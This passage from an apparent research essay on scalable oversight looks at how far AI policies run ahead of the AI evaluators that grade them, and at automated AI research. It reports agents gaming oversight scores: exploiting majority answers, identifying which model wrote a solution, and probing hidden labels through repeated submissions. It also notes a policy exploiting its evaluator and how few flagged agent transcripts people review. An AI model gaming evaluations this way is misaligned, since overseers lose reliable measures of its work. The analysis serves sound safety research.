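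The same post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found faster growth, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the change came around April 2024.

The lag model measures general capability, which is only a rough guide to the skill gap. It gives a lead of 1 when developers build the judge from the policy, but a policy can exploit an evaluator of equal or greater capability, as one policy did with gpt-oss-120b. A proof checker, by contrast, can remain reliable however capable the policy becomes.

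### If checking skill grows at a different rate

The model also assumes that a more capable model is better at checking by the same proportion. Engels and colleagues found that this varies between tasks. To include this, let *s* be the number of doublings in checking skill that an evaluator gains from each doubling in general capability. Suppose that a policy and an evaluator of the same age are evenly matched today. After *t* months, the policy leads by

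(1 − *s*)*t*/*T* + *sL*/*T* doublings

The first term grows or shrinks with time, and the second is the effect of the lag. The table uses invented values of *s*, with a four-month doubling time and a six-month lag.

| Gain in checking skill, *s* | Lead today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

When *s* is 0.8, removing the lag would close the gap today, but the policy's lead would return to 2.3 within two years. In the long run, *s* matters more than the lag. Leike's argument suggests that *s* can be at least 1 when evaluators have AI assistance, while Wentworth's suggests a value below 1 for problems without a certificate. Researchers have not measured *s* for the open-ended work that Leike and Wentworth disagree about most, and it may change as models improve.

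### Does automated research speed up both sides?

AI models now do much of the research that produces their successors. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September estimate. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

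Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, though it did none of the measured work entirely on its own. These estimates depend on an AI judge from the same family as the model it rates.

The 26% figure doesn't separate work that improved policies from work that improved evaluators. Anthropic also published the split of its compute between AI development and safety research, but work on evaluators could fall under either heading. According to IT之家, the company warned that safety research usually needs less compute, so safety's share of compute doesn't represent its share of the total effort.

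METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. At twice the old rate, an evaluator that lags by six months misses as much progress as one that lagged by a year did before.

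The public can't check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through. That check might have given outsiders some idea of whether both sides were speeding up.

People can review very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of these. These systems monitor agents at work and don't supply training rewards, but human graders would face a similar shortage of time.

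### Choosing experiments

An automated researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight machine learning tasks. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The paper compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each task.

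Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date. With a six-month lag, the newer model would be 4 times as efficient as the older one but produce results only 1.3 times as good. The lag model's prediction therefore depends heavily on what "capability" means.

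Some of the tasks involved modeling human preferences, which is what a reward model does, so these skills could help evaluators too. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The two models lost similar proportions, so the experiment gives no evidence that progress is slower when the scoring method is hidden.

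When they weren't given a score, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have been better at both building an evaluator and doing the research, though this compares only two models.

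Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less evidence that models can judge well which experiments to pursue. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. AI auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they matched more often than the experiments the models had written first.

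### Research with and without a score

Automated research probably moves faster when agents can measure success. They can try many ideas, keep those that score well and build on them, even if they don't fully understand why an idea worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and labs have concentrated their training. It cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

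Researchers can often measure a policy easily, for example by counting the problems it solves. An evaluator's test accuracy is a less reliable measure of its quality, so researchers have to train a policy against the evaluator and then check the results with something more reliable.

An invented example shows how this could favor policies. Suppose AI agents make the measurable part of research five times as fast and don't affect the rest. If 80% of the work on policies is measurable, that work becomes 2.8 times as fast overall. If only 40% of the work on evaluators is measurable, that work becomes 1.5 times as fast. The gap grows even though work on both speeds up.

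The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that agents can make rapid progress on oversight when it is scored, but also that they find ways to game the score. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding data, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models' solutions were usually right. They also recovered some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score moved.

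None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit. If so, automating research on evaluators will increase the demand for good evaluators before it increases the supply. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would ease this bottleneck, because agents could then work on problems that have no clear score.

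### How a waiting period would change the lag

Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build the next one. This could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether the new model may grade answers during the wait. If capability doubles every four months and evaluators are six months behind policies, for example, policies are 2.8 times as capable as their evaluators. If the rule also barred the new model from grading, a 90-day wait could raise the lag to nine months and the ratio to 4.8. The wait would also slow progress, but the doubling time would have to lengthen from four months to six to bring the ratio back to 2.8.

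If the rule exempted grading, the lag could stay at six months, and the same slowdown would reduce the lead to 2. Developers could reduce the lead further by using the wait to build a new evaluator. Anthropic's current 14-day wait makes little difference either way, since the lead would rise only to 3.1 even if the wait covered grading.

### The forecasting record

Many forecasters have underestimated how fast policies would improve. Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September.

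The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This fits the idea that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check, although economic effects are slow for many other reasons.

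This record counts against any prediction that evaluators will catch up because policies are about to improve more slowly. Evaluators built from the same models have probably also improved faster than people expected, so the record doesn't show that evaluators will fall behind. But if evaluators lag by a fixed number of months, forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress will also underestimate the policy's lead in capability.

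Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, included many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in frontier research, where clear scores are rare, as it does on their eight tasks.
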